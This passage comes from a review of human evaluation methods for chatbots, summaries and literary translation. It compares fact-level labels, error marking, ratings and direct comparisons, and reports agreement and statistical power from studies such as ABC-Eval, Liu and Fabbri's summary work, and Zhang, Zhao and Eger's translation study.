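| Rating the conversation | 2.3 | 1–3 | 1 | 2.8 minutes |
| Comparing conversations | 0.8 | 0–2 | 1 | 4.4 minutes |

Annotators also agreed more on most of the yes-or-no labels than on ratings or comparisons. The comparisons were unlikely to detect small differences because there were only 32 for each pair of chatbots. Even without ties, one chatbot had to win 23 of the 32 (72%) for the result to be significant.

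A significant difference on a label also doesn't necessarily mean a difference in quality. For example, ABC-Eval records how often a chatbot changes the subject, but a higher rate could be good or bad. Finch and colleagues concede that rating whole conversations may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality. An annotator could rate five conversations in the time it takes to label one.

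For summaries, however, checking individual facts produced more agreement than ratings did. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) divided human-written reference summaries into single facts, and annotators checked which of them appeared in each system's summary. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.75, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 when they rated summaries from 1 to 5.

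The ratings seemed to reflect general taste. When annotators rated how well summaries covered an article, the systems' average scores correlated at 0.93 with ratings from annotators who had not seen the article and at 0.88 with summary length. After a correction for length, these average scores had almost no correlation with the fact-based scores.

Among four systems, GPT-3, an early large language model, ranked first by coverage rating (3.76) but last by the share of reference facts in its summaries (27%). Its summaries had the same average length as those of another system, BART, which was rated 3.52, so length cannot explain the difference in their ratings.

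Checking summaries against reference facts made the judgements more reliable, but it measured only whether a summary included those facts. A summary gets no credit for an important fact that the reference writer left out, just as the lease checklist gives no credit for spotting the machinery. Liu and colleagues also found that ratings made without a reference, though less reliable, had greater statistical power than the fact-based scores, so they separated systems more easily. This may be because the systems differed more in style and length than in which reference facts they included.

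### Literary translation with few errors to mark

Error marking can fail in a similar way when good writing involves more than avoiding mistakes. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, tested whether evaluators would prefer published human translations of literature to machine translations. They assumed the published translations were better because experienced translators had the whole book to work from.

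| Method | Human preferred to leading systems | Human preferred to weaker systems |
|---|---|---|
| Students marking errors with MQM | 42.7% | 91.0% |
| Students rating from 0 to 6 | 42.5% | 87.3% |
| Students choosing the best and worst | 82.1% | – |
| Professionals rating from 0 to 6 | 94.4% | – |

The students' error marks distinguished human translations from those of weak systems, but not from those of leading systems such as GPT-4o and DeepL. About 17% of GPT-4o's translations contained no marked errors but fell short of the human versions in wording or style. Literary translators also sometimes omit or alter something on purpose, which an annotator may mark as an error.

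The students did just as badly with a plain rating, so detail was not the only problem. They did much better when they chose directly among four or five translations. Professionals did well with the same plain rating but did not use MQM, so the study cannot show whether expert error marking would have worked. The study was also small, with four students and four professionals across four language pairs. Still, the results fit those of Freitag and colleagues, who found that the choice of annotators mattered more than whether they marked errors.

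### Which details were worth collecting

Detailed judgements were most useful when annotators could check a specific point and the systems differed on it. ABC-Eval's label for false facts separated all six pairs of chatbots, but its label for offensive replies separated none because the chatbots almost never wrote offensive replies. Expert error marking distinguished all eight English–Russian translations, and separate judgements of coverage helped in evaluating research reports.

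Detailed criteria helped less when they left out the important difference between answers, or when that difference lay in how well the parts of an answer worked together. A lawyer may give full marks for coverage to an answer that gives poor advice, and a student may find no errors in a lifeless translation. Splitting such a judgement into more items may only produce more ties.

Evaluators can combine methods, though mixing the results does not always help. Smith and colleagues pooled turn-by-turn comparisons with comparisons of whole conversations. The pooled results favoured BlenderBot 80%, 54% and 69% of the time against the three altered versions. Pooling therefore erased most of BlenderBot's lead over the version without dialogue training, which it had beaten 93% of the time in turn-by-turn comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that experts instead use a rubric as a guide while they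 compare two answers. The criteria would remind them what to check, but they could still prefer an answer for a strength that no criterion mentions.
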